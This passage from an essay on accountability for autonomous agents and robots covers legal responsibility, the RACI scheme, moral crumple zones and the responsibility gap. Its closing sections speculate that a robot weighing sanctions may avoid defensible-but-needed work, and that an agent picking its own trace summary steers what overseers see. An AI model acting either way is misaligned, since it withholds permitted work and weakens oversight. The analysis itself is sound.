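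*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "downstream principle", under which whoever accepts an input is responsible for acting on it. If a tool gives an agent a false result, the agent should have rejected it. The principle always identifies who is responsible, but sometimes unfairly. If the dispatch system wrongly listed room 12 as empty, the robot would be responsible for acting on that listing, even if it had no means of checking it. Whoever maintains the list would also have less reason to correct it.

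Organisations can also solve this by naming the accountable person in advance. In the RACI scheme, several people can be responsible for doing a task, but exactly one is accountable for it. Kacianka and colleagues apply the scheme to the fatal Uber crash. One causal path to the accident runs through the safety driver and another through the developers who disabled the emergency braking, and nobody can separate the two contributions without more data. Uber hired the driver and employed the developers, so in the paper's model Uber is accountable whichever contribution was larger.

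An organisation might wrongly name someone with little control. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a collision. The hospital should therefore not name the night nurse, who cannot change the robot's settings. A manager who can change them or take the robot out of service is a better choice.

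### Can a machine be accountable?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents his argument, the law cannot hold the machine responsible because it is not a legal person, and the developer cannot be responsible for behaviour that nobody could predict. Users and operators also lack full control, so nobody is responsible.

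Sifakis leaves responsibility with people and organisations because people can lose their reputation and freedom, whereas jailing a machine makes no sense. Matthias's argument is also stronger for blame than for compensation. Under the Dutch traffic law that Prakken describes, a car's owner usually has to compensate an injured child even if nobody drove badly, and a legislature could make a similar rule for robots. But holding humans responsible still leaves open which humans. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that current designs do not settle whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for it.

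Cranefield and Oren want software agents to both give and demand accounts. Kacianka and colleagues argue that a machine can make decisions and explain them, but that it must answer to a person or organisation that others can sue, because otherwise the link to the legal system is lost. Chopra and Singh are stricter, since the parties in their accountability relationships are always people or organisations.

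Much of this dispute comes from treating accountability as a single thing. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which explaining one's conduct and facing the consequences are separate elements. The supply robot in the earthquake could explain its decisions, and the operator could correct it by changing its norm, but it could not compensate the wounded. A sanction would influence it only if its designers had given it a goal that the sanction would block. It therefore makes sense to let the robot answer questions about its decisions while a person or company remains liable for the consequences.

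### What accountability costs

James March and Johan Olsen, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, observed that people who expect to answer for their decisions become more wary of change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren think that rational agents designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem, because it stems from human psychology. They also suggest that such an agent might choose plans because they include logging or count as best practice. Their first claim seems optimistic, because an agent that weighs possible sanctions has a reason to do whatever is easiest to defend. If the hospital investigates every intrusion but no late deliveries, a robot of this kind may stop entering bedrooms.

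Checks also accumulate, because inquiries tend to add them and rarely remove any. Cranefield and Oren mention university staff who have to supply ever more documents for approval. In their own scenario, after the drone crashed in the cold, the operator made every drone include temperature in its battery check, although the fault may have affected only drones from warm countries. The hospital could give each new check an expiry date and renew only those that had found a problem.

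Finally, a full trace is too long for most people to read. Cranefield and Oren suggest that the agent choose a summary, which the accountee can then ask questions about. But this lets the agent being judged decide what the accountee sees first. The privacy officer can reduce this risk by checking the summary against a few minutes of the independent recorder's log.
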